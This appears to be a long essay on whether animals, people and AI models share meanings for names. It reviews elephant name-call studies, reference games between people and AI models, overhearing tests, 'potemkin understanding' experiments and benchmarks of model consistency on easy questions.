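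Yovel's standard is that more than one caller should use the same name. Pardo and colleagues tested for this by training the program on some callers and testing it on others. It identified the addressee correctly for 1.1% of calls, no better than with scrambled measurements. Calls by different elephants to the same addressee did resemble each other slightly. The researchers think that elephants may share names and that the program had too few calls per addressee to find them. Yovel also considers the sample of fewer than 500 calls very small for such a study. For now, there is fairly good evidence that calls single out an individual, but only weak evidence that the whole family uses the same name for that individual.

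### What makes a test strong

Four features do most of the work in these experiments:

- **Novel items.** Chaser had rehearsed her thousand names for years, but not "nose Lips". New items also have to differ from the old ones in ways that matter. A second white woolly lamb would not have shown whether the collie in the shape experiment went by shape, size or texture.
- **No cues.** The person who asks should not know the answer, or the subject should not be able to see that person. The visor, the cloth barrier and the hidden loudspeaker each do this differently. None of them removes cues in the items themselves, such as a smell on a toy or one word being far more common than the other.
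- **Separated hypotheses.** Before the test, the researcher works out what a subject would do if the rival explanation were true, and chooses trials where that response is wrong. Fourteen trials with Chaser did more against Bloom's objection than 145 tests of 20 toys each, because in nine of the 14 a dog that only fetched would have failed.
- **A reaction without the usual stimulus.** If vervets climb when there is a call but no leopard, the call must be doing the work. The same goes for an infant who learns a word while its object is hidden. The response should also depend on which signal it is, because an animal that runs from every loud noise would pass as well.

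## Do AI models and people settle on the same words for the same objects?

Chaser the dog had to learn the toy names that Pilley and Reid chose, but people talking to each other can also make up names as they go. Two colleagues might start with "the printer that jams when you open the left tray" and call it "Lefty" within a few days. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory since the 1960s, and researchers now run the same experiments with AI models in place of one or both people.

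### Naming things that have no name

Most of these experiments follow a repeated reference game that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986. Two people get the same set of pictures in different orders, and neither can see the other's set. One, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, has to find it. After going through the whole set, they start again with the pictures in a new order.

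The pictures are usually tangrams, figures made by arranging seven flat pieces. A tangram has no usual name, and one person sees a dancer where another sees a bird, so the partners have to find a description that works for both. If the pictures showed an apple and a car, the partners would say "apple" and "car", as any two English speakers would, and the experimenter would learn nothing about what these two had worked out together.

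The descriptions start long and get shorter. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becoming "the dinosaur". The short version is good evidence of a shared referent because it would probably fail without the pair's earlier exchanges. A stranger who heard "the dinosaur" might pick any of several lumpy figures. If the matcher keeps picking the right one, she is probably relying on those exchanges, and the director leaves out the rest because he expects her to. In Armstrong's terms, "the dinosaur" is a good symbol for that figure over a tiny set of environments, namely this pair's conversations. A bored director also says less, so a shorter description counts as evidence only if the matcher still picks the right figure.

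Psychologists call the reuse of an expression entrainment. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called the agreement behind it a conceptual pact, which holds between two particular partners, who can revise it at any time. *Private Etymology* (2026) cites later work by Metzing and Brennan on partners who unexpectedly replace an established expression with a new one. Listeners may then have difficulty, so they seem to link the expression to the person as well as to the object.

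Researchers record how often the matcher is right and how many words the director uses. They also measure how much of a description comes from the round before. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, compute this overlap from the content words, which include "tall" and "basket" but not "the" or "with". If $W_i$ is the collection of content words in the description from round $i$, counting repeats, then

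$$\text{overlap}_i = \frac{|W_{i-1} \cap W_i|}{|W_i|}$$

Suppose a director describes a basket as "tall woven basket, narrow neck, like a vase" in round 1, "the tall vase with the dark rim" in round 2, and "the tall vase" in round 3. Two of the four content words in the second description, "tall" and "vase", also occur in the first, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Both content words in the third also occur in the second, so the overlap is 2/2, or 1.

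Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions. For round 3 it gives 2/4. Dropping words lowers the score, even though people do this when they form a pact. A director who repeats the same fifty words every round scores 1 on both measures, so overlap means little without the length of the descriptions.

Picking out the same object is also different from describing it the same way. A matcher may choose the right figure whenever she hears "the ice skater" and still call it "the one with the diamond head" when it is her turn to direct. Or both partners may say "the dark round basket" and have different baskets in mind. Accuracy measures whether the partners pick out the same object, and overlap measures whether their descriptions match. In games where one partner directs throughout, overlap mostly compares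 the director's descriptions with his own earlier ones, so a high score may only show that he is consistent.

### People playing with GPT-5

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had each pair play 50 turns with a grid of 10 tangrams. Each figure was the target once in each of five blocks. After every turn, both partners saw which figure was the target and which one the matcher had picked, and they swapped roles. A pair could be two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, or one of each. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, plus some notes on format. Nobody told the people what kind of partner they had, but 83% of those who played with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

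| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Jaccard overlap with previous block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure at the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Picking at random would be right 10% of the time, so the mixed pairs did communicate. But after 50 turns they were still less accurate than human pairs had been at the start.

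The copies of GPT-5 began about as badly as the mixed pairs, so the model's first descriptions weren't clear even to another copy of itself. By the second block they had reached 86%. Jones and colleagues take this jump as a sign that the copies built real conventions from their shared history, although the copies still wrote nearly as much as before.

People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. A smaller model, used to sort the descriptions, classed 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% from pairs of GPT-5s. GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and diamonds, sometimes with an analogy mixed in. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short label that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Directors generally stuck more closely to a description that had worked last time than to one that had failed, but GPT-5 showed no such difference when its matcher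 was a person.

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the first result was due only to GPT-5's long descriptions and overuse of geometric terms. They gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt (a prompt is the text a model receives before it answers) with instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, a description might begin as "leaping dancer" plus a list of parts and end as "leaping dancer".

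With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were about as long as those between people, and just over half of GPT-5's descriptions were analogies. People took GPT-5 for a human 59% of the time, compared with 12% with the ordinary prompt. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompt, but human pairs were still much more accurate and reused more of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt used short descriptions and achieved high accuracy.

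So style can't be the main problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must see the figures in compatible ways before they can agree on a label such as "leaping dancer", and that two copies of one model do so from the start.

A less interesting explanation is that GPT-5 doesn't see tangrams very well. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* by Wang and Rambow (2026), eight models tried to find objects from descriptions that people had written for other people. On tangrams, the later GPT-5.5 fell 40.5 percentage points short of human matchers, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro fell only 6 points short. It is hard to separate poor eyesight from a different way of seeing, because two copies with the same distorted view of a figure would still agree with each other. Either way, Gemini's result suggests that the gap in the mixed pairs may have more to do with GPT-5 than with AI models in general. (The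 comparison is rough, because the human matchers played under somewhat different rules.)

### Baskets, and two studies that disagreed

Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets, which have no individual names either. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out of a slightly larger set. The two kept the same roles for four rounds and could chat freely, so the matcher could ask questions. The AI partner was GPT-5.2, with extra reasoning switched off to keep replies quick.

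| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | Above 90% by round 4 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | Fell about 15 points per round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% by round 4 |

Of the four combinations of director and matcher, pairs with a human director and GPT-5.2 as matcher exchanged by far the most words and messages, and GPT-5.2 kept bringing back terms from earlier rounds. When GPT-5.2 directed, it added new details to descriptions that had already worked, so the overlap between its wording and the previous round's dropped in rounds 3 and 4. Some human matchers asked for clarification at first and then seem to have given up.

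The transcripts also show that GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after round 1. The score depends on placing each basket in the right position, so a matcher who understood every word would still have lost points. Part of the decline is therefore weak evidence of whether the partners shared a meaning.

These AI pairs got worse with practice, while those of Jones and colleagues got better. Members of both teams then ran a joint study to find out why, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 played 40 basket games of five rounds each. Half the games used a prompt like the one in the earlier basket study, which advised the director to be concise but informative. The other half used a version of the humanlike prompt, which required one or two words in later rounds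 and put "SERIOUSLY" in capitals.

With the milder prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and neither shortened their descriptions much. The blunt prompt cut these figures by 63% and 76%, respectively. By round 5, GPT-5.5 pairs were describing all 12 baskets in 32.7 words, fewer than three per basket, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". Their overlap with the previous round reached 1.00, and their accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 pairs also became brief, but their accuracy in the last round was 92.5%, perhaps partly because labels such as "dark round basket" fitted more than one basket.

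The prompt therefore explains why one team saw short labels and the other didn't. It doesn't explain the falling accuracy, because this time GPT-5.2 stayed accurate with the mild prompt too. My best guess is that the fall had to do with memory.

In the earlier basket games, the models kept the transcripts of past rounds but not the pictures of the baskets described in them. The joint study added the old pictures and feedback on which placements had been right, and corrected some of the code. It didn't test these changes separately.

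It is debatable how much a model's failure to shorten its descriptions matters. Talking takes effort for people but not for a model, which may be the only reason the model's descriptions stay long. Zeng, Paige and colleagues see a real failing, because the mild prompt asked for concision and the models still hadn't inferred what that meant after four rounds with the same baskets. But this is a failing of economy, since a matcher can still find the right basket from a sixty-word description. Long descriptions do, however, provide weaker evidence of shared meaning. Success with sixty words about handles and rims may show only that both partners know the words "handle" and "rim", whereas success with "bunny red eye" requires a more specific shared meaning.

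As of December 2026, there seem to be no published results from repeated reference games with models later than GPT-5.5, and the joint study paired GPT-5.5 only with itself. The evidence on how people and AI models play these games together comes mainly from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Because those results changed so much with the prompt and the available pictures, they are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

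Outside these games, it isn't clear whether people or AI models adapt more to the other's wording. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. According to the study's summary, people took up the model's expressions more often than it took up theirs. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined a large collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that users adapted their wording less than the model did, and about as much as people do with each other. But this second study measured convergence in wording generally, which can happen without the speakers agreeing on names for things.

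### Partners who never met

If two copies of GPT-5 describe a figure in the same words, they may have agreed on those words during the game, or their shared training may have led them to use those words anyway. Similarly, two strangers from the same town might both call a crossroads "the Gallows" without ever having settled on the name together.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues separated these explanations with artificial pairs. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5s play a tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. They built each artificial pair by matching a round in which one real pair discussed a figure with a round in which another real pair discussed the same figure. The two rounds came from about the same point in their games, had similar numbers of messages, and nearly always ended in success. They then measured the overlap as if the speakers had been talking to each other.

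Both speakers in an artificial pair know the task, have talked about the figure before, and have whatever their training or upbringing gave them. They lack only a history with each other. If overlap in wording comes from agreements made during the game, it should drop in the artificial pairs, but if it comes from common training, it should stay the same.

People shared more wording with their real partners than with the partners in artificial pairs, whom they had never met. About one message in five in the real human pairs contained shared wording, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in the artificial pairs. The researchers found only 14 shared expressions across all 21 artificial human pairs. GPT-5 agents overlapped about as much in both kinds of pair, with shared wording in 97.9% of messages in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones.

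This undermines overlap as evidence that two copies of a model have formed a pact. It is weaker evidence that they formed none, because the scores were already near the maximum. GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as the human ones, and messages that long will nearly always share some phrase. A second measure, of the amount of shared wording, was slightly higher for the real AI pairs in the middle of the games. The agents also had less chance to form pacts. Their games ended as soon as one of them gave away the target's label, so they referred to each figure only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Running the control on the two- and three-word labels from the joint study would be a better test, because every copy is unlikely to come up with a label like "bunny red eye" every time.

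The result also needn't contradict Jones and colleagues. Their copies of GPT-5 went from 56% to 99%, and common training can't explain that rise by itself, because the copies already shared that training in the first block. They may have got most of their words from training and then learned from the feedback which figure went with which description. In that case, they would have built a shared link between words and object during the game, even if they never negotiated the words themselves.

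Common training is as valid a way to share a meaning as explicit agreement. People learn nearly all their words that way. But two GPT-5s may agree on meanings that they don't share with us. A few games suggest that their agreement may not extend to models from other companies either. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the pairs placed only a quarter to a third of the baskets correctly in the first round, compared with 92% for two GPT-5.2s. They ran each combination at most twice, so this is only a hint.

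### Listening in on people

A model can also try to follow a pact it had no part in making. In an overhearing test, the model reads the transcript of a game between two people and tries to pick the same objects as the matcher, but it can't ask questions. This tests whether the model can work out what people mean without requiring it to describe anything itself.

Overhearing is hard for people too. In a 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, matchers who took part in the conversation were nearly perfect. Overhearers who heard every word got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round, when the descriptions were already short, got only 68% to 73% right.

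Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave seven models the transcripts of ten human pairs who had matched pictures of dogs and baskets. The recordings dated from 2001 and had never been published, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data. The human matchers had made no mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average accuracy in any round, 76.5%, and no model improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. These models are now old, and they did badly partly because they had trouble keeping track of a long conversation. When GPT-4o received one description at a time instead of a whole transcript, its accuracy on dogs rose by almost 16 points.

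Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, got a much more encouraging result from four openly available models, which read transcripts of tangram games and chose among 12 figures. The models did only slightly better than chance with no history, but reached about 80% accuracy when given the earlier turns of the same game. They reached only 30% to 50% with turns from other people's games, and also did poorly when the researchers removed the earlier turns about the figure in question. This fits the idea of a pact, because knowing what one group calls a figure doesn't reliably tell you what another group calls it.

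But Tan and colleagues' models may not have needed to use the figures. Each figure had a fixed letter, and the history gave the right letter after every description. A model that had read "ice skater" followed by C could answer C at the next "ice skater" by matching text. Wang, Li and colleagues shuffled the pictures every round, which blocks this shortcut, and their models didn't reliably improve. The two studies used different models and pictures, so the shuffling may not be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues' models also made different mistakes from people. How hard a turn was for a model correlated only weakly with how hard it was for people (0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two groups of people, when everyone read the turns in their original order).

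People can usually tell which tangram a stranger is describing, even with no earlier conversation to draw on. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six older image-and-text models on the first message that human directors wrote about each of 12 figures. The models found the right figure 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. Bingham also built a program with no trained vision, which searched the web for pictures using the director's words and compared their outlines with the tangrams by old-fashioned geometric methods. It did about as well as the best of the six models, so a system can score near 40% on this task without doing anything we would call seeing a figure as a dancer.

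In Wang and Rambow's more recent tests, the models could ask questions. Asking helped when they started from a description they could refine or repair. They asked the most questions but did worst when they started with no description and had to find the object through yes-or-no questions. They were often more confident than their accuracy justified. A matcher that doesn't detect its own confusion won't ask the questions that human partners use to repair a bad description before it becomes a habit.

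### Training models to be brief

If models ramble because they have no incentive to be brief, one remedy is to reward brevity in training. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. Gemma played repeated games with a listener model, using four pictures at a time. For each target picture, Gemma wrote four descriptions, and the listener guessed the target from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed. The training included no examples of people forming pacts.

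The researchers then had the trained model describe pictures to people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster than they did to models without this training. Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model rewarded only for success became slightly wordier during the game, and when a model was rewarded only for brevity, a listener model's accuracy was close to chance.

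This is evidence that people and AI models can form conventions with each other. The networks that invented their own signals were also trained on success, but their codes were hard for people to interpret. Gemma started from English, and people could still follow it after it had learned to shorten its descriptions. However, the model did all the describing, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would adopt a label that a person proposed, which is where GPT-5 struggled. The task was also a good deal easier, with four pictures to choose from rather than ten.

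Speakers also watch their listeners. If a friend's eyes land on the right bowl halfway through your sentence, you can stop talking. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to give a model this kind of feedback. They trained a listener model on recordings of people's eye movements to estimate where a person would look after each word. They then trained a speaker model with rewards based on those estimates, and tested the speaker model on people.

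| Speaker | Average words | Human listeners found the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Rewarded when gaze moves closer to the target | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| Rewarded if gaze ever lands on the target | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| Rewarded if a listener without gaze finds the target | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| People's own descriptions | 3.4 | 92.5% |

No version of the model had both the shortest descriptions and the highest success rate. The version with four-word descriptions was no better than the untrained model at getting people to the right object, but it used far fewer words. Gaze may not be the only reason for the shorter descriptions. A speaker trained with the same kind of reward, but with a listener model that pointed at its best guess after each word, averaged 4.4 words and a 73.9% success rate. People used fewer words than any of the gaze-trained speakers and succeeded more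 often.

Each description was given only once, so the speaker and listener had no chance to form a pact. The photographs also stayed in place, so a speaker could give an object's position without naming it. For a bowl of sauce, the four-word speaker wrote "Bottom-left", where a person had written "bowl on bottom left". Both descriptions lead the listener to the bowl, but the model's would work just as well for a listener who did not know what a bowl was. Repeated reference games prevent this by giving the two partners their pictures in different orders.

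## Does a model use a word as it defines it?

In a reference game, the matcher's choices test the director's words. A tester can also check whether a single agent uses a word as it defines it. Someone who defines a haiku as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables should be able to pick the haikus out of a pile of short poems, write one about rain, and repair one that has lost its last line, because all these tasks depend on the same rule. If an agent states the rule correctly but then writes lines of five, eight and five syllables, its definition was a poor guide to how it uses the word.

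Teachers rarely ask for all of this. They hear a good definition, perhaps set a question or two, and assume that the student can do the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works with people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and each misunderstanding tends to show up in everything they do with the concept. A student who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make that mistake in her definition as well as her poems, so a teacher can detect it from the definition.

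The argument has an exact form. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

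A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly has the concept, because a person who misunderstood it would get at least one wrong. The same is true of a language model only if any way it could misunderstand the concept is also a way a person could. Otherwise, it could answer every keystone question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages. The same worry applies to GPT-4's bar exam score.

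### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Each model first gave the keystone, a definition of each concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts. In the classifying task, they judged whether something was an example, such as whether two words formed a slant rhyme (a near rhyme like "worm" and "swarm"). In the generating task, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and using dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, they turned something into an example or a non-example, such as by filling a gap in a haiku. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce the rhyme, and then correctly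 said that its words didn't rhyme.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of such questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classifying, where a coin toss would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues double this share:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

Suppose a model defines slant rhyme correctly but misjudges three of ten word pairs. Its error rate is 0.3 and its potemkin rate is 0.6. One can read the 0.6 as the share of questions on which it guesses, since a model that knew four answers and guessed the other six would get about three wrong.

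Overall, the potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Only the first is doubled, so classifying had the fewest errors, although it looks like the hardest task. The plain error rates also differed a lot between subjects:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
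| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All questions | 28% | 40% | 40% |

(The rows for single subjects are averages over the seven models.)

Missing concepts alone don't easily explain these differences. Some game theory prompts required a 3×3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without somebody else losing) and no repeated numbers. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still get this wrong. For the biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, which may be why the models did worse at recognising biases than at producing them.

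### Does the model agree with itself?

A model that misuses a word may be consistently applying a slightly wrong concept, like the student with her eight syllables, or it may be using the word inconsistently. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, they gave each item back to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an example. The test counts only how often a model's answer disagrees with what it was originally told to write, so nobody has to mark the answers.

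On average, a model's answers contradicted each other 11% of the time (the published score, again doubled, is 0.22). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and, on game theory, 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly worse than a coin toss. It was below 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its working before it answers.

A model can score well here without sharing our meaning. If it always took a haiku to have lines of five, eight and five syllables, its use of the word would match its definition perfectly. A bad score is more informative, because it is evidence against the model having any stable meaning for the word, whether ours or another.

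A second automatic test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered each one, wrote a subtly wrong answer to each, and later graded the answers. About 31% of its grades conflicted with whether it had meant the answer to be right or wrong. Each conflict means that either the answer or the grade is mistaken, but the test misses unintended errors that the model grades as correct. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore call the resulting potemkin rate a lower bound.

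That reasoning shows that the model made a mistake, but not that the mistake was about the concept. In one question, the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of another person's mother. The model correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. Perhaps it doesn't fully understand "third cousin", but it may also have lost count of the generations, as people do. The grading instructions also told the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct. This might help explain why o3-mini, which hardly ever disagreed with itself in the first test, got about a third of its grades wrong in this one.

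### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, so nobody knows the human potemkin rate. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. It also objects to the assumption behind the keystones, on the grounds that students memorise definitions to pass exams and then can't apply them. The post treats the doubling as a way to make the numbers bigger and "corrects" all three columns by halving them. This is a mistake for the generating and editing columns, which were already plain error rates. Even so, the post's author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time.

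The objection about students seems right, and Heilman's stroke patient, who could name objects but not draw inferences between words, is a more extreme case. Human misunderstandings are therefore less regular than the keystone argument requires, although a gap this large is unusual in a healthy person.

The researchers anticipate and answer two objections. The first is that one correct definition is too little evidence that a model understands a concept. They simulated adding classification questions to the test and found only modest gains. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 95% of the time would do that in only 60% of cases. The second objection is that the tasks were too hard. They reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Each example is persuasive,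 but the researchers hand-picked them, so they don't show how often people would fail.

A similar gap appears in tests of whether models can reason about other minds. *Position* (Riemer et al., 2025) distinguishes "literal" performance, such as predicting what a partner will do, from the "functional" ability to adapt to that partner, and finds that doing well on one doesn't imply doing well on the other.

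### The dead woman who went to work

Armstrong had noticed the same kind of gap in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In *More GPT-3 and symbol grounding*, he gave it a text in which every line began by saying that a woman had died on Friday the 5th. The first five lines added, in turn, that she went to work on each day from Monday the 1st to Friday the 5th. The last line stopped after "On Saturday the 6th". GPT-3 assigned a probability of over 99.7% to a continuation in which she went to work again. Yet when Armstrong asked directly whether people who die can go to work, it replied that there was no evidence of this.

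He then deleted the sentence about her death from every line but the first. GPT-3 still most often wrote that she went to work, but it now sometimes wrote that she was found dead or stayed at home. Armstrong concluded that the repetition, the death and the weekend were competing patterns. He could strengthen each of them. Adding "It's the weekend!" made it more likely that she stayed at home, and moving the death to the last line made endings about death more likely. He had first concluded that GPT-3 had no understanding of "died", but now concluded that it had some, "but not a lot".

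One reader replied that a text which repeats a death on every line looks like a poem or a joke, and that a person might also give the dead woman perhaps a 30% to 50% chance of still going to work. This is a fair objection to the method, because GPT-3's task was to continue a text, and a likely continuation needn't be a sensible statement about the dead. Another reader asked whether "she was found dead" would become less likely if the woman had died on Sunday the 7th instead. This would be a good control, because the date wouldn't affect the predictions of a model that merely associates "died" with "dead".

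### What makes a mop a mop

People can say what would happen to a thing if some facts about it were different, which a dictionary rarely covers. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave models an experiment that psychologists had run on people in 2004. In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and later John uses the object on another spill. Other versions spoil one detail, for example by making the object from plastic bags on a stick or giving it a different history. The subject judges whether John probably wiped up the water, whether the story shows what a mop is for, and whether "mop" is the right word for the object.

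According to the theory behind the experiment, the maker's purpose affects the result only through the object's structure, and the user's goal affects it only through the user's actions. Once a story has described the cloth and the stick, Jane's reasons for making the object should matter little. So for each of the three questions, the theory predicts that a spoiled structure will do more damage than a spoiled history, and a spoiled action more than a spoiled goal.

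GPT-3 got only three of the six right on a seven-point scale, and four when it answered yes or no. GPT-4's answers were much like people's, correlating with them at 0.92 on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3's. GPT-4 also treated the question about the name differently from the other two, as people do, whereas GPT-3 answered all three nearly the same way. GPT-3 had passed an ordinary comprehension test on "mop", "pencil" and "whistle", so that test did not detect a real difference between the models.

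The experiment covered only these three objects, and its materials had been in print for almost two decades, so GPT-4's training text may have included them. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to treat success on such tests as evidence of human-like processing. Still, a failure that looked like a limit of language models was gone in the next generation. The seven models in the Potemkin study are also old now.

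### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture.

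Every model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The study's main score is stricter. It is the probability that four answers to each of the four questions, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$, then

$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

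If a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to draw four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so the family score is 33%. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, with scores ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

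These figures don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed on during development. But most of the models they tested came out later, so the questions weren't chosen to make those particular models fail.

Another AI model sorted the wrong answers and classified about 73% as errors of visual perception, and a second model found nearly the same share. The most common of these errors were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. A model that counts three steamless mugs when there are four may still have the right meanings for "mug" and "steam". In another 8% of wrong answers, models answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This is closer to what GPT-3 did with the dead woman, when it followed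 a familiar pattern despite a detail that should have mattered.

People also make mistakes on easy questions. The human testers, who had only pen and paper, got 80.3% of the original questions right, or 90.8% after the researchers removed any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. On one discarded question, which asked for the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left out a letter or added one. Nobody would conclude that they didn't know what a capital letter was. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions in text, nine people averaged 83.7%, and its makers have since struck out the claim that people beat every model tested.

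Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question repeatedly or give them the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. If a person got each question right 90.8% of the time and the errors were independent, she would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so she would probably do better, but it isn't obvious that she would reach 86%.

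People and models make mistakes on different kinds of questions. The people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, while the models did the reverse. This supports the Potemkin study's premise that models go wrong in ways people don't, but it doesn't show that the models lack the concepts.

### A missing concept, a slip or the wording?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired native speaker who says "the keys is on the table" hasn't forgotten English grammar. But if a tester can call any error a slip, no result will count against understanding, so the tester needs independent evidence that the error was a slip.

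Repeating the questions provides such a sign. A model that gets 30% of answers wrong might fail the same three questions out of ten every time, or it might fail every question three times out of ten. Only the second pattern looks like slips. GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors mostly fit the first pattern. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so it nearly always got the same dozen or so questions wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the study, the figures were 84% and 53%, which suggests many more slips.

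More time to work should also reduce slips. When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. Some small models made clear slips, working out the right result step by step and then writing down a different one.

The researchers argue that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This is weak evidence, since someone guessing with a one-in-four chance of being right would succeed at least once in 16 tries for 99% of families. A better argument is that when one of the stronger models failed a question in a family, it usually answered the other three correctly all six times. A model without the concept should have had trouble with those too.

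The wording of a question can also produce errors, which may be perfectly repeatable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that models will be sensitive to wording because they learn from language rather than from ideas. It also notes that models sometimes succeed with irrelevant or misleading instructions, which makes it doubtful that they follow the instructions they are given. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers reworded a text-labelling instruction without changing its meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while using synonyms made little difference.

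Small changes in a survey question shift people's answers too, and a model's sensitivity to wording isn't always arbitrary. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that changing the prompt generally changed a model's labels more often on texts that human coders disagreed about, although this varied between models. The shared meaning itself may be vague when applied to such texts.

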